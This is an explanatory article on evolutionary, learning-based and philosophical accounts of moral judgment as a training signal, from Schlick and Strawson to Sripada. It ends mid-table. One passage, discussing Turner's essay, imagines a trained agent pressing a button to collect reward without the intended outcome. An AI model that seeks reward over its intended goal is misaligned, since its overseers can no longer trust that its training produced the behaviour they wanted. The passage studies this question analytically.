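# Moral judgment as a training signal: evolutionary and learning-based accounts of praise, blame and punishment

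## What it means to call moral judgment a training signal

Moral judgment includes the praise, blame and punishment that people give one another for what they have done. These responses seem odd if one considers only the past act, because they cannot undo it and they carry risks. Someone who scolds a friend may lose the friendship, and someone who punishes a stranger may start a fight. A family of theories in psychology, biology and philosophy explains the responses by their effect on later behavior. A person blamed for an act may weigh that act differently at the next opportunity, and so may a person who merely watched. According to the training-signal account, moral judgment exists because it has this effect.

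In the study of learning, a training signal is whatever a learner uses to correct its own behavior. In *Punishment in Humans*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2015) applies this idea only to punishment, which he thinks evolved to teach social partners how to behave in later encounters. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) use the broader term *evaluative feedback* for any reward or punishment that one agent gives another to change the other's future behavior. This includes smiles, scowls and spoken praise, as well as giving food and inflicting pain.

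### Four premises

The argument behind the account runs as follows:

1. Agents choose by comparing the values of their options, where the value of an option is the total reward that an agent has learned to expect from it.
2. Feedback from others changes those values, both in the person who receives it and in people who watch.
3. Those who give the feedback, or their kin, allies or groups, gain from the change.
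4. So natural selection can favor a disposition to judge, or individuals can learn one.

Step 4 shows only that such a disposition could arise in this way. The full account also claims that the disposition people actually have did so historically, which is much harder to show.

### A child who hoards toys

Ho and colleagues give the example of a father whose daughter keeps her toys to herself. He wants her to share them with her playmates, so he scolds her when she hoards them and praises her when she shares. The example is simple enough to put into numbers, which requires five terms.

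*Reward* is how good or bad an experience is for a learner at the moment it happens. Say that having all the toys to herself is worth 3 to the girl, a shared game is worth 1, and her father's angry voice is worth −4.

The *reward function* is the rule that determines which experiences count as rewarding and by how much. For the girl, it is the list of numbers just given. She did not choose it, and evolution probably set a large part of it, much as it made honey pleasant and bee stings painful.

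*Value* is a learned estimate of the total future reward that an option will bring. Shutting the playroom door before a visitor arrives gives the girl no pleasure, but it has value for her if it leads to an afternoon alone with the toys. Her estimates can be wrong. Sharing over many afternoons may lead to a lasting friendship, but her estimate leaves that out if she has never had such a friendship.

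A *policy* is a learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The girl's policy is to take the option with the higher value but occasionally try the other one.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time.

Reward and value are the terms people most often confuse. Ho and colleagues distinguish them by whether they have to be consistent, which is true of values but not of rewards. Someone who cannot digest lactose may find ice cream delicious and the nausea afterwards awful, and there is nothing incoherent about that. But it would make no sense to put a high value on opening a jar of honey and a low value on reaching into it, if reaching in is the only way to get the honey.

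Now for the scolding. Suppose for simplicity that nothing further follows from either choice, so that the value of an act is just the girl's running estimate of the reward it brings. After each try she revises the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is her estimate, r is the reward she has just received, and α is the learning rate, the share of her error that she corrects each time. With α = 0.5, her estimate moves halfway from what she expected to what she got. When her father scolds her for hoarding, she feels both the pleasure of the toys (3) and the sting of his anger (−4), so her reward for hoarding is −1.

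| What happens | Reward | Value of hoarding | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any scolding | | 3 | 1 |
| She hoards and he scolds | −1 | 3 + 0.5(−1 − 3) = 1 | 1 |
| She hoards and he scolds again | −1 | 1 + 0.5(−1 − 1) = 0 | 1 |
| She shares | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.5(1 − 1) = 1 |
| She hoards and nobody scolds | 3 | 0 + 0.5(3 − 0) = 1.5 | 1 |

After one scolding, she values the two options equally. After two, she values sharing more, so she shares. Later she tries hoarding again, perhaps to find out whether her father is listening. Because he isn't, she goes unscolded, and that one try raises the value of hoarding to 1.5, above that of sharing, so she prefers hoarding again. If he stays away, the next try raises it to 2.25, and further tries bring it closer to 3.

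The scolding has to reduce her reward by more than 2, the gap between hoarding and sharing. A milder scolding would leave hoarding more rewarding however often he repeated it. He also has to scold her often enough. If he scolds a fraction p of her attempts to hoard, hoarding brings her 3 − 4p on average, which drops below 1 only when p is more than one half. Even then, a learner with a learning rate as high as 0.5 puts so much weight on the latest attempt that hoarding once without being scolded can change her choice.

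Praise fails differently, because its effect fades when the praise stops. Suppose the father praises sharing, and his praise is worth 4, so that sharing yields 5. Two praised attempts raise its value from 1 to 3 to 4, above hoarding's 3. The first time he says nothing, sharing yields 1 again, its value falls to 2.5, and she goes back to hoarding. Unlike the scolded child, who had to disobey before she could unlearn her lesson, she unlearns hers by doing as she was told. Psychologists call this fading extinction, and Ho and colleagues consider it a serious limit on any theory in which children treat feedback as a reward to collect. Parents hope the effect will last without them, and it can if the child takes the feedback as information about what is worth doing or comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

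### What the premises require

With the example in hand it is easier to see how much each premise assumes.

Feedback can change only choices that depend on learned values (premise 1). Ho and colleagues mention the koala, which eats eucalyptus leaves from the branch but not the same leaves plucked and laid on a flat surface. Its refusal is a fixed response to a stimulus and involves no learned value that scolding could change. People's choices about toys, money and favors are mostly not fixed in this way, so the premise seems to hold for people, at least approximately.

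Exactly what changes in the person judged (premise 2) is more open. In the toy example, it is the value of one act. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, propose that the mind holds a *welfare trade-off ratio* for each familiar person, a threshold for how much harm one will do that person for a given gain to oneself. With a ratio of 5:1, someone would impose a cost of 4 on another to gain 1, but not a cost of 6. On their theory, the function of punishment is to reset such variables in the offender and in other people who might be tempted. The two accounts differ in how far a lesson spreads. If hoarding gains the girl 2 and costs her playmate 4, she will hoard whenever her ratio toward that playmate is above 2:1. A scolding that brings the ratio below 2:1 will stop the hoarding and also change what she does about the last biscuit and the better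 seat, whereas one that only lowers the value of hoarding toys will not affect those other choices.

Petersen and colleagues also think that people keep two such ratios, a monitored one for choices that the other person or that person's allies will probably find out about, and an intrinsic one for choices made in private. If a girl's father has reset only her monitored ratio, she will share while he is in the room.

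People also interpret punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Scientists at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research have built a computational model of what people conclude from watching an authority punish someone. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), observers judge both how acceptable the act was and how legitimate the authority is, and a punishment that seems too harsh can make them think the authority wants something other than justice. A small brother who hears the scolding may learn that hoarding is bad, or that his father is in a temper. According to the abstract of the study, *What people learn from punishment*, observers who start from different beliefs can remain as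 divided as before after watching the same punishment. So the premise holds in the weak sense that feedback changes values, though not necessarily in the direction the judge would like.

The judge has to gain more from judging than he loses by it (premise 3). If a father loses c in effort and tears by scolding, and the scolding produces n extra acts of sharing that are each worth b to him, he gains overall when nb > c. When he scolds his daughter, n is large. When he scolds a stranger on a train, n is close to zero, at least for him. The words "kin, allies or groups" matter so much in the premise because somebody else will meet the stranger again. But if a whole group benefits while one person bears the loss, each member does better by leaving the scolding to someone else, a problem that any evolutionary version of the account has to address.

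Finally, premise 4 offers two routes to the disposition to judge. Selection could have favored ancestors who felt moved to blame. Or the father could be learning by the same update rule as his daughter, so that when he scolds and the quarrel in the playroom stops, scolding gains value for him. Culture may do more than either route suggests. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people's actions transmit rules and also create, in each new generation, the mental processes that grasp the rules and put them into practice. If she is right, much of the disposition to judge could be useful in the way the account describes without being an inherited adaptation for that use.

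### Function, motive and justification

Suppose a father shouts at his daughter because he is furious and wants her to feel bad. People may also have tempers like his because, long ago, angry parents raised children who got on better with others. And it may be wrong to shout at a small child. All three claims can be true at once. The first is about what he wants (his motive), the second is about why the disposition to judge exists (its evolutionary function), and the third is about whether he ought to shout (the justification).

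Biologists have long distinguished function from motive, or made a similar distinction. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, call an explanation *ultimate* if it concerns why a behavior exists and *proximate* if it concerns how the behavior works. In one of their examples, crying exists because it brings care, but a baby cries because it is cold or hungry, without planning to get care. The chapter *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* warns against confusing function with motive in the case of a mother's love, because organisms have no motive to spread their genes, even if they sometimes behave as though they did.

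The training-signal account is compatible with the fact that people who punish often want the wrongdoer to suffer and give little thought to his improvement. A retributive motive (the wish to make a wrongdoer suffer because he deserves it, whatever the effects) could have evolved because it led our ancestors to train one another, just as hunger evolved because it led them to eat. But if every motive is compatible with a training function, no fact about motives can count against the account, and its defenders need evidence of another kind.

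That evidence concerns fit. A disposition that exists to change future choices ought to respond to the things that make such change likely and worth having. Comparisons across species and societies help here, and so do mathematical models of whether the disposition could have spread. The toy arithmetic already gives one prediction: the penalty that stops the hoarding depends on how much the girl enjoys hoarding, and how hard her playmate cries does not enter into it. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) describes four experiments with 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 people in the United States. Participants wanted extra penalties, over and above restitution, and wanted them higher for repeat offenses and for intentional ones, as the training-signal account would lead one to expect. But they also wanted harsher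 punishment when the victim had suffered more and the aggressor had gained no more, and they wanted victims repaid in the currency of their loss. That looks like compensation mixed in with deterrence. (It is also evidence about sentiments first, and about function only by inference.)

Praise may need a separate explanation from blame. Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose that praise is mainly for building relationships, while blame is mainly for punishing and for signaling the blamer's own character. If so, the effect of praise on the praised person's conduct could be a by-product, just as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood.

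To learn why people punish, researchers study situations in which different motives would lead to different behavior. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money to give a recipient, and a third person may then punish the dictator. If the game is anonymous and played only once, a third person who cared only about money would never punish. Yet adults and children do punish stingy dictators, in both industrialized countries and small-scale societies. These results show that punishers care about something besides money, but not what it is. Researchers can learn more by varying what the punishment can accomplish. Yale researchers found that children as young as four will give something up to punish a wrongdoer, and are more willing when they believe the punishment will teach a lesson (Neuroscience News, *Children More Willing to Punish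 if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’*). The evidence from adults is mixed. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, remark that people punish with surprising disregard for whether it works, although the same people adjust finely to what they stand to gain or lose when they are the ones being punished.

Experiments alone cannot settle whether blame is justified. On a forward-looking account, the effects of blame on future conduct are what justify it. Facts about those effects then matter a great deal, but one still needs the ethical premise that better conduct is worth the distress. For a retributivist, the facts that matter are what the wrongdoer did and whether he could help it. The function of blame cannot replace either kind of argument, because premise 3 requires a gain only for those who give the feedback. An older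 child who hits the girl whenever she keeps her toys, until she hands them over, can train her by exactly the same steps, from 3 to 1 to 0. Evidence that retributive feelings evolved because they trained other people also does not establish that nobody deserves to suffer, unless one adds that the process which produced the feelings had no tendency to make them match what people deserve.

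## Philosophical arguments that blame exists to change future choices

Philosophers came to a forward-looking account of blame through the problem of free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes judging someone morally responsible as, roughly, crediting that person with certain powers and seeing the act as coming from the use of those powers. But if every choice has causes that reach back before the chooser's birth, as determinists hold, it is hard to say what power could make blame fair. On the forward-looking account, blame can be fair even if the wrongdoer could not escape those causes, as long as it can influence his later choices.

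This claim concerns what justifies blame, not what its function is, but it shares with the training-signal account the premise that feedback changes later choices. Both therefore need to explain why blame can seem right even when it cannot change anything.

### Blaming the person a sanction can reach

Moritz Schlick was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who distrusted any question that neither science nor logic could settle. He said free will was such a question in "When Is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics* (1930). According to the reconstruction in Bonicalzi's *Free Will* (2024), Schlick traced the problem to two meanings of the word "law". A law of the state compels people by penalizing something they want to do, whereas a law of nature only describes what happens. Even if psychologists found laws that described every human choice, those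 laws would not force anyone's choices, just as the laws of astronomy do not force the planets to orbit the sun. For Schlick, people are free when nothing stops them from acting on their desires, wherever the desires came from.

He proposed one of the laws himself. According to his law of motivation, people choose whichever end seems most pleasant when they think of it. A child who gives a friend the larger piece of cake also follows this law, because the thought of the friend's disappointment spoils the pleasure of keeping that piece. The law is close to the premise that agents choose by comparing the values of their options, so the obvious role for blame is to change the value of one of those options.

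Schlick defined punishment by its effect on future conduct. In a passage quoted in Sherburne's *Responsibility, Punishment, and Whitehead's Theory of the Self*, he called it "an educative measure" that forms motives, partly to keep the wrongdoer from repeating the act and partly to keep others from copying it. He thought it barbarous to suppose that more suffering could make up for past suffering. On his view, the person responsible is the one whose motives the punishment has to affect. If a robber points a pistol at a cashier and the cashier hands over the money, scolding the cashier will not prevent the next robbery, but punishing the robber might. A great-grandparent whose vices the robber inherited is not responsible either, because nobody can determine how much he contributed or influence him now. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, summarized the view by defining a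 man as morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can improve the motives that led him to it.

Schlick went further and argued that responsibility requires determinism. If choices had no causes, sanctions could not influence them, and punishment would be pointless. That seems too strong. Karl Popper, as Bonicalzi notes, thought it absurd to deny that anything lies between strict determinism and pure chance, and a sanction that only makes theft less likely is still useful. Scolding can likewise work on the girl who hoards her toys, even if she occasionally tries an option at random.

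J. J. C. Smart reached a similar position in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the paper aims to refute the libertarian theory of free will, which holds that some free choices have no sufficient prior causes, and then to ask how people should change their attitudes to praise and blame. Smart compares two boys who have not done their homework. Tommy is too stupid to do it, so threats and promises will make no difference next time. The other boy is lazy, and a schoolmaster's threats can change what he does. There is therefore a point in blaming the lazy boy but not Tommy, even if both failures have causes outside the boys' control.

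Smart also distinguished praise that only grades a person, as when people admire a woman's good looks without supposing that she is responsible for them, from praise that also holds the person responsible. He recommended that people keep grading one another's characters and using blame where it works, but stop thinking that a wrongdoer deserves blame because he could have acted independently of every cause.

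### A dog, a dying man and an innocent stranger

Campbell, a Glasgow philosopher, believed that responsibility requires a break in the chain of causes. He tested Schlick's definition against ordinary judgments, beginning with a dog that steals the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well improve its motives in future, so Schlick's definition makes the dog morally responsible, although nobody thinks it is.

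Campbell's explanation was that people assume the dog could not help it. A determinist can instead say that the dog differs from a thief because it has no idea that the chops belonged to somebody or that taking them was wrong. (Bonicalzi adds that, according to more recent scholarship, ordinary ideas of free will are less libertarian than Campbell supposed.) But Schlick cannot use the determinist's explanation with his account as it stands. His only test was whether a sanction can influence the motives, and the update rule that lowers the value of hoarding for a girl could also lower the value of stealing chops for a dog.

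Suppose a dying man writes to his brother, confessing that he cheated him out of a farm, and dies before the letter arrives. The brother burns the letter and tells nobody. His blame cannot change what the dead man does, and nobody else will learn from it, but it still seems reasonable for him to blame the dead man. Campbell made the same point using historical writing, which often assigns responsibility to people whom sanctions can no longer affect.

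Bonicalzi finds this unpersuasive, because Schlick cared whether the motives could be reached in principle. The Vienna Circle similarly held that a meaningful statement had to be verifiable in principle, even if nobody could check it today. Campbell anticipated this reply and doubted that Schlick could accept it, since on Schlick's theory responsibility matters only for controlling future conduct. Campbell seems right about the difficulty. If reaching the motives in principle is enough, the definition gives the right answer about the dead brother, but it loses the reason for caring about reachable motives, which was that somebody could influence them.

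Punishing an innocent person is a standard problem for any theory that justifies punishment by its effects. In one example, a constable has not caught the thief in his village, but the thefts will stop if people believe he has, so he locks up a passing stranger. On one reading, Schlick can say that the stranger is not responsible, because the motive for the thefts never acted on him. But Schlick also wrote that the question of responsibility is only a matter of knowing whom to punish so that punishment achieves its goal, and half of that goal was deterring others. To rule out punishing the stranger, he has to require that the person punished committed the crime, and that requirement does not follow from the good effects of punishment.

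Campbell gave a gentler example with the same structure. A sincere but muddled man endangers the public by doing what he believes is his duty, at great personal sacrifice. Most people would let the authorities pressure him to stop, and many of them would also admire him. Campbell also pointed out that people make allowances for a wrongdoer who had a wretched childhood, although there is no reason to think that such a person's motives are any harder or easier to change.

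All this counts heavily against Schlick, who claimed to be describing what people ordinarily mean by "responsible". It counts less against Smart, who wanted to reform ordinary practice and could reply that the brother's anger is natural but pointless. The stranger in the cell is a problem for Smart too, because his proposal seems to recommend an injustice in that case.

### What resentment responds to

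In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson called those who think blame can survive the truth of determinism optimists, and those who think it cannot pessimists. The optimists he had in mind defended blame as useful for regulating behavior. His pessimists replied that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. Strawson agreed that the optimists' account left something out, but he did not think it was contra-causal freedom.

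Strawson looked at how people feel when they deal with each other directly. If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less, if at all. People care a great deal whether others act toward them with goodwill, and they feel resentment, gratitude or hurt depending on what an act shows about this. Strawson called such feelings *reactive attitudes*. They rest on a demand that others show some degree of regard, which varies with the relationship. Blame expresses the complaint that someone has failed to meet that demand.

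Excuses make sense on this view. "He was pushed" and "he didn't know" leave the agent open to resentment in general, but show that he did not lack goodwill on this occasion. "He's only a child" instead presents him as someone on whom we cannot make the full demand. The optimist explains these excuses differently, by claiming that blame is useless for regulating behaviour in all such cases. That is doubtful for accidents, because scolding a child who breaks a cup by mistake might well make the child more careful, yet "I didn't mean to" normally softens the scolding.

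Strawson's view also gives the right answer about Campbell's dog and the other awkward cases without appealing to the effects of blame. A dog cannot fully take part, if at all, in relationships that carry a demand for regard. The dying man showed ill will when he betrayed his brother, and his death does not change that. The stranger in the village showed nobody any ill will.

The training-signal account concerns the function of blame, not its motive. Strawson said that he was not much concerned with the general causes of reactive attitudes, so his objection may do the account little damage. The account would be plainly inadequate as a theory of what people think and feel when they blame, and a person who did think "I am modifying his future behavior" would be treating the other as something to manage or cure.

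Even his own account of forgiveness is partly forward-looking. He wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly to give up that attitude for the future. If blame leads to such an apology, it has changed more than the value of one act, because the offender has given up a disregard that would have shown itself in many others.

### Effects that justify a practice

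A theory can keep the appeal to effects and avoid Schlick's problems by changing what the effects justify. *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* distinguishes what justifies punishment as an institution from what justifies any particular use of it. The effects may justify only the institution. For example, a parking regulation is justified because it keeps streets clear, but a warden who writes a ticket needs to know only that the car was on a yellow line. Similarly, the practice of blame might be justified by its effects, while each act of blame is judged by the rules of the practice, such as "blame only those who acted with ill will".

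In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that the important effect of praise and blame is to gradually develop agents who notice moral considerations and act on them. He thinks this happens over many years and across a whole community, even when a particular rebuke has no effect. He separately argues that people are responsible when they can recognize and respond to the relevant moral considerations in their circumstances. Vargas accepts that ordinary thinking about responsibility contains libertarian ideas about free will, and proposes to drop them.

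Victoria McGeer accepts much of this, but in "Building a Better Theory of Responsibility" (2015) she argues that Vargas's justification for holding people responsible should affect his account of the capacity that makes someone a responsible agent. If people stay alert to moral considerations partly because others hold them to account, then being open to correction is part of that capacity. On her view, a man who would never notice on his own that he interrupts women, but does notice once his colleagues complain, has the relevant kind of sensitivity with his colleagues' help.

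Anneli Jefferson, in "Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited" (2019), moves closer to Schlick again. She defines a responsible agent as one who can develop or maintain moral agency through being held responsible. On this definition, responsibility comes in degrees, because people differ in how much being held responsible can affect them. She accepts that some people may not be responsible, because it cannot affect them at all.

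These theories handle the case of the dog well. Punishment can train the dog to leave chops alone, but it cannot get the dog to consider that the chops belonged to someone. A small child can consider this to some extent, which fits Jefferson's view that the capacity comes in degrees.

They can also allow the brother to blame the dying man who cheated him. The man was capable of responding to moral considerations and acted with ill will, and a sensible practice of blame would not excuse him because he had only an hour left to live. Jefferson's view has an uncomfortable result for people whom blame could never have affected. The more thoroughly someone has hardened himself against other people's complaints, the less responsible he becomes, whereas Strawson's resentful victim would say that the hardening made the wrong worse.

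For the innocent stranger, the toy arithmetic helps. Hoarding brings the girl 3 − 4p on average when her father scolds a fraction p of it. Suppose that through carelessness or bad temper he also scolds a fraction q of her sharing, which then brings her 1 − 4q. Sharing is the better option only if

1 − 4q > 3 − 4p, that is, p − q > 1/2.

If he scolds 80 percent of the hoarding and none of the sharing, sharing scores 1 and hoarding scores −0.2. If he also scolds 40 percent of the sharing, its score drops to −0.6, below that of hoarding. Punishing the innocent cancels part of what punishing the guilty has taught, so a practice whose purpose is to teach has reason to forbid it.

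The constable can answer that nobody will find out, since the villagers will think q is zero as long as they take the stranger for the thief. A practice-level theory still condemns what he does, because a good rule forbids it. But the constable can ask why he should follow the rule on the one occasion when breaking it does more good, and that is hard to answer with a theory that rests on effects. Smart made this objection to rule-based versions of utilitarianism in the 1950s and called following the rule in such cases "rule worship". Jefferson discusses a similar case, in which blaming someone who is not responsible would benefit other people's moral agency.

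Justifying the practice of blame, rather than each act of blame, fully answers the case of the dog. It answers the cases of the dying man and the stranger only for someone who already has a reason to stick to good rules. Explaining why people blame doesn't require such a reason. Natural selection and learning can produce dispositions, and a disposition that is effective in most cases will also operate where it can have no effect. This can explain the brother's anger at a dead man without justifying it.

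### An agent that cannot choose its own rewards

All these replies to Campbell and Strawson assume that blame has a suitable target, an agent who could come to act well. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argues in the slides of his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no agent built to do reinforcement learning meets this condition. Such agents include many artificial systems and, if some cognitive scientists and philosophers are right, human beings. Sripada finds the claim about human beings plausible but considers it an open empirical question.

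He illustrates it with an agent that moves through a small maze of states. Some paths lead to cheese, worth 10, and others to grapes, worth 0. With enough experience the agent learns which actions lead to cheese, and takes them. The argument then goes like this:

1. A reinforcement learner has a reward function that its designer or its biology specified in advance. The function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.
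2. An agent acts *knowingly* if its estimates of value are accurate, and *competently* if it makes no slips in acting on them.
3. An agent that rewards only cheese can end up with grapes by ignorance or by accident. Acting knowingly and competently, it can only choose cheese.
4. In the same way, an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently choose good acts over bad ones.
5. Nor can it learn its way to a better reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which its learning counts anything as an improvement.
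6. An agent in this position is not morally responsible for its bad acts.

Step 5 draws on a general feature of machine learning. A learning algorithm adjusts some quantities (the parameters) to do better by some measure (the objective). It cannot adjust the measure itself, because it would need another measure to determine which changes were improvements. Sripada accepts that some tastes are acquired. A boy may have an innate liking for his father's company and for displays of athletic skill, and through these become attached to the Detroit Lions, after which a Lions win is rewarding in itself. In this case, biology fixed in advance the basis on which attachments form.

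Sripada claims that his argument has an advantage over two well-known arguments against responsibility. In his Consequence Argument, Peter van Inwagen starts from determinism and argues that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these together settle what someone does, that person is not responsible for it. Galen Strawson (the son of P. F. Strawson) argues that to be responsible for an act, a person must also be responsible for the desires behind it. Sripada needs neither premise and can instead point to a particular component of the agent and say what it prevents.

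He goes through several attempts to rescue the agent.

Although a maze with a few paths is nothing like a human life, a larger maze with room for planning and self-control would give the agent more ways to get cheese but still wouldn't let it want grapes instead.

Suppose the agent follows its learned recommendation with probability x and otherwise does the alternative. This randomness makes the agent less predictable, but choosing grapes by rolling a die isn't choosing them knowingly and competently.

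One could give the agent several candidate reward functions and let it learn which to adopt, but it would then need a higher-order reward function to score them. Somebody has to specify that function in advance too, and it limits which candidates the agent can knowingly select.

Perhaps an agent's reward could be formal, such as "do whatever morality requires". Through moral reasoning, this agent might find that it could not will everyone to follow its principle of deceiving people for gain, and drop the principle. But an agent whose reward was "do whatever your selfish interests require" could reason its way to the same verdict on deceit, and the verdict would not motivate it to stop deceiving people.

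*The analogy with Bayesian learning.* This is the most interesting attempt. A Bayesian learner starts with prior probabilities and revises them by the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take two people, one who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on a hypothesis and one who starts with 9 to 1. Show both of them ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratios multiply to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so the doubter ends at 6,561 to 1 and the believer at 531,441 to 1. Their different starting points hardly matter any more. Could different reward functions wash out with experience in the same way?

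Sripada answers that the analogy pairs the wrong parts. A Bayesian revises prior probabilities, so their counterpart in reinforcement learning is the agent's estimates of value, which do converge. The counterpart of the reward function is the standard of accuracy used to grade beliefs, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 or 0). No amount of evidence leads a learner to replace accuracy with some other standard. The reply shows that although experience brings two Bayesians together, it need not bring a cheese-lover and a grape-lover together.

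### Whether blame needs more than a responsive learner

Someone who holds a forward-looking view can accept steps 1 to 5 and reject step 6. Suppose that taking cheese is wrong, and that the agent's reward function also assigns −12 to an angry voice. When nobody objects, cheese brings the agent 10 and grapes bring it 0. When people reliably shout at cheese-takers, cheese brings it 10 − 12 = −2, so it knowingly and competently chooses grapes, with its reward function unchanged. What the agent can knowingly choose depends on both its reward function and the world, which includes other people's blame. Schlick would call this agent responsible. He would excuse an agent whose reward function gave no weight to any sanction, because sanctions could not change its choices, and he would also excuse Smart's Tommy.

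Sripada's definition allows this answer, since he calls an agent responsible if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. If blame is appropriate because of its effects, a fixed reward function does not prevent an agent from being responsible. He could reply that he means *true* responsibility, in which the agent deserves blame, and that an agent which avoids cheese for fear of being shouted at is still pursuing rewards it did not choose. On that reading, his argument challenges retributivism but not the views of Schlick and Smart.

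Step 6 also appeals to an intuition that not everyone will share. For P. F. Strawson, resentment responds to ill will, and an agent that knowingly and competently pursues its own ends in ways that harm other people clearly has ill will. The argument's conclusion is also broader than the intuition supports. Sripada concludes that reinforcement learners are not responsible for anything they do, but the intuition he appeals to concerns only an agent with a bad reward function. An agent with a good one is equally unable to knowingly choose the worse act, but it is much less obvious that its inability to be cruel makes its kindness undeserving of praise.

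His argument does challenge Vargas. An agent that leaves the cheese alone only because people shout is responding to the shouting, not to whatever makes taking the cheese wrong. Vargas requires responsiveness to moral considerations, so his account depends heavily on what a learner can come to care about. Sripada's Detroit Lions example therefore matters more than Sripada allows. If attachments form through company and approval, then other people help form them, even though the basis was there beforehand. For Vargas's purposes, whether praise and blame can steer this process matters more than whether it counts as rational learning, as Sripada asks. This is an empirical question about both human learners who might adopt a teacher's reward function and artificial agents that might internalize social reward.

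### What a reward-trained network aims at

Step 3 assumes that a trained agent aims at what its reward function rewards. In the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this does not follow. He is concerned mainly with networks trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act, but training does not require the network to represent reward or aim at it.

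A small example shows how. Let an agent choose between cheese and grapes, with a single adjustable number θ, so that it picks cheese with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

After it picks cheese and the trainer's program records a reward r, a basic policy-gradient method makes the change

θ ← θ + α r (1 − P).

With θ = 0, the agent picks cheese half the time. With α = 1 and r = 2, one rewarded choice raises θ to 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, and P to about 0.73. The reward appears in the formula for updating θ but not in the formula for P. When training ends, r is no longer used, but the preference for cheese remains. Turner's point is weaker for learners like the girl in the toy example, whose V is an explicit estimate of how much reward an act will bring.

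Suppose that a button in the maze would register a reward of 1,000 with no cheese at all, and that the agent never pressed it during training. Someone then tells the trained agent about the button, which would require a more capable agent than one with a single parameter. The agent will press the button if training made it seek reward, but if training made it seek cheese, it has no more reason to do so than a person has to take a drug merely because the drug would feel wonderful. Turner's argument shows that we can't tell from the reward function which of these agents training will produce. It doesn't rule out the reward-seeking agent or predict which one will result in a given case.

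Sripada can defend step 3 with his definition of "knowingly". An agent that passes up the button does not have an accurate estimate of the total reward to come, so by step 2 it is not acting knowingly. But this is not the ordinary meaning of the word, since the agent may know exactly what the button does, what cheese is and what follows from each choice. When people excuse someone because he did not know what he was doing, they do not mean that he failed to maximize a quantity used in training. So step 3 is doubtful in the everyday sense of "knowingly", and in Sripada's sense it is true by definition and no longer supports step 6. His definition suits agents that choose by accurate forecasts of reward. As Sripada says, it is still an open question how far people are such agents.

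A reward can represent only some moral categories. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) compares the parts of a reinforcement learner with the categories that philosophers use to evaluate conduct. Rewards come in degrees, as do goodness and the strength of a reason, but right and wrong do not. A reward can therefore represent how good or bad an act is in some respect, or a reason for or against it, but not that the act is wrong or that a response is fitting. Wrongness and fittingness apply to acts and policies, and in a reinforcement learner they depend on which policy is best overall.

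Knoks and Slavkovik add that morality needs a reward function separate from the one for the agent's self-interest, since what is best for an agent can be morally bad. Even then, a single number can represent only one kind of moral reason, but a broken promise and a drowning child seem to involve different kinds. Using several reward functions helps represent these differences.

Taken purely as a reward of −4, the father's scolding makes hoarding worse for the girl by a definite amount. If she liked the toys enough, she could decide out of self-interest that hoarding was worth the scolding. But when he tells her that hoarding is wrong, he isn't offering to let her hoard in exchange for being scolded, and a child who answered that she was happy to accept the scolding would have misunderstood him.

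## Hypotheses about why the disposition to blame evolved

In "The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism" (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favor animals that help non-relatives if the recipients return the favor later. But an animal does better by taking favors and returning none. Trivers thought people had evolved a defense against such cheats, an anger he called *moralistic aggression*. It might stop the victim from continuing to help the cheat or, in extreme cases, lead the victim to injure, kill or exile the cheat. It might also frighten the cheat into returning favors in future, which is the only one of these effects that counts as training.

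Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker applied the idea to animals generally in "Punishment in Animal Societies" (1995). They use "punishment" to mean harming an offender in a way that makes it less likely to repeat the offense. A dominant animal that bites a subordinate for taking food spends energy and risks injury, but it recovers the loss if the subordinate leaves the food alone afterwards. Such punishment can be selfish, since biting would also deter a subordinate that had found the food first.

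### Partner control and partner choice

In *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* (January 2026), Gibson imagines two early humans, Ha and Lok, gathering honey. Ha climbs a tree and cuts down a beehive with a hand axe, while Lok waits below with an animal hide to catch the hive and suffocate the bees. But as the hive falls, Lok gets scared and jumps out of the way, and the hive splatters on the ground.

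Ha could shout at Lok to make him do better next time (*partner control*) or find someone else to gather honey with (*partner choice*). Suppose that each caught hive is worth 10 to Ha and that Lok catches half of the hives. If Ha shouts, Ha loses 4 through bad feeling, and Lok then catches 80 percent. If Ha finds a new partner, Ha loses 12 through time and trouble, and the new partner catches 90 percent.

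| Trips still to come | Ha does nothing | Ha shouts at Lok | Ha changes partners |
|---|---|---|---|
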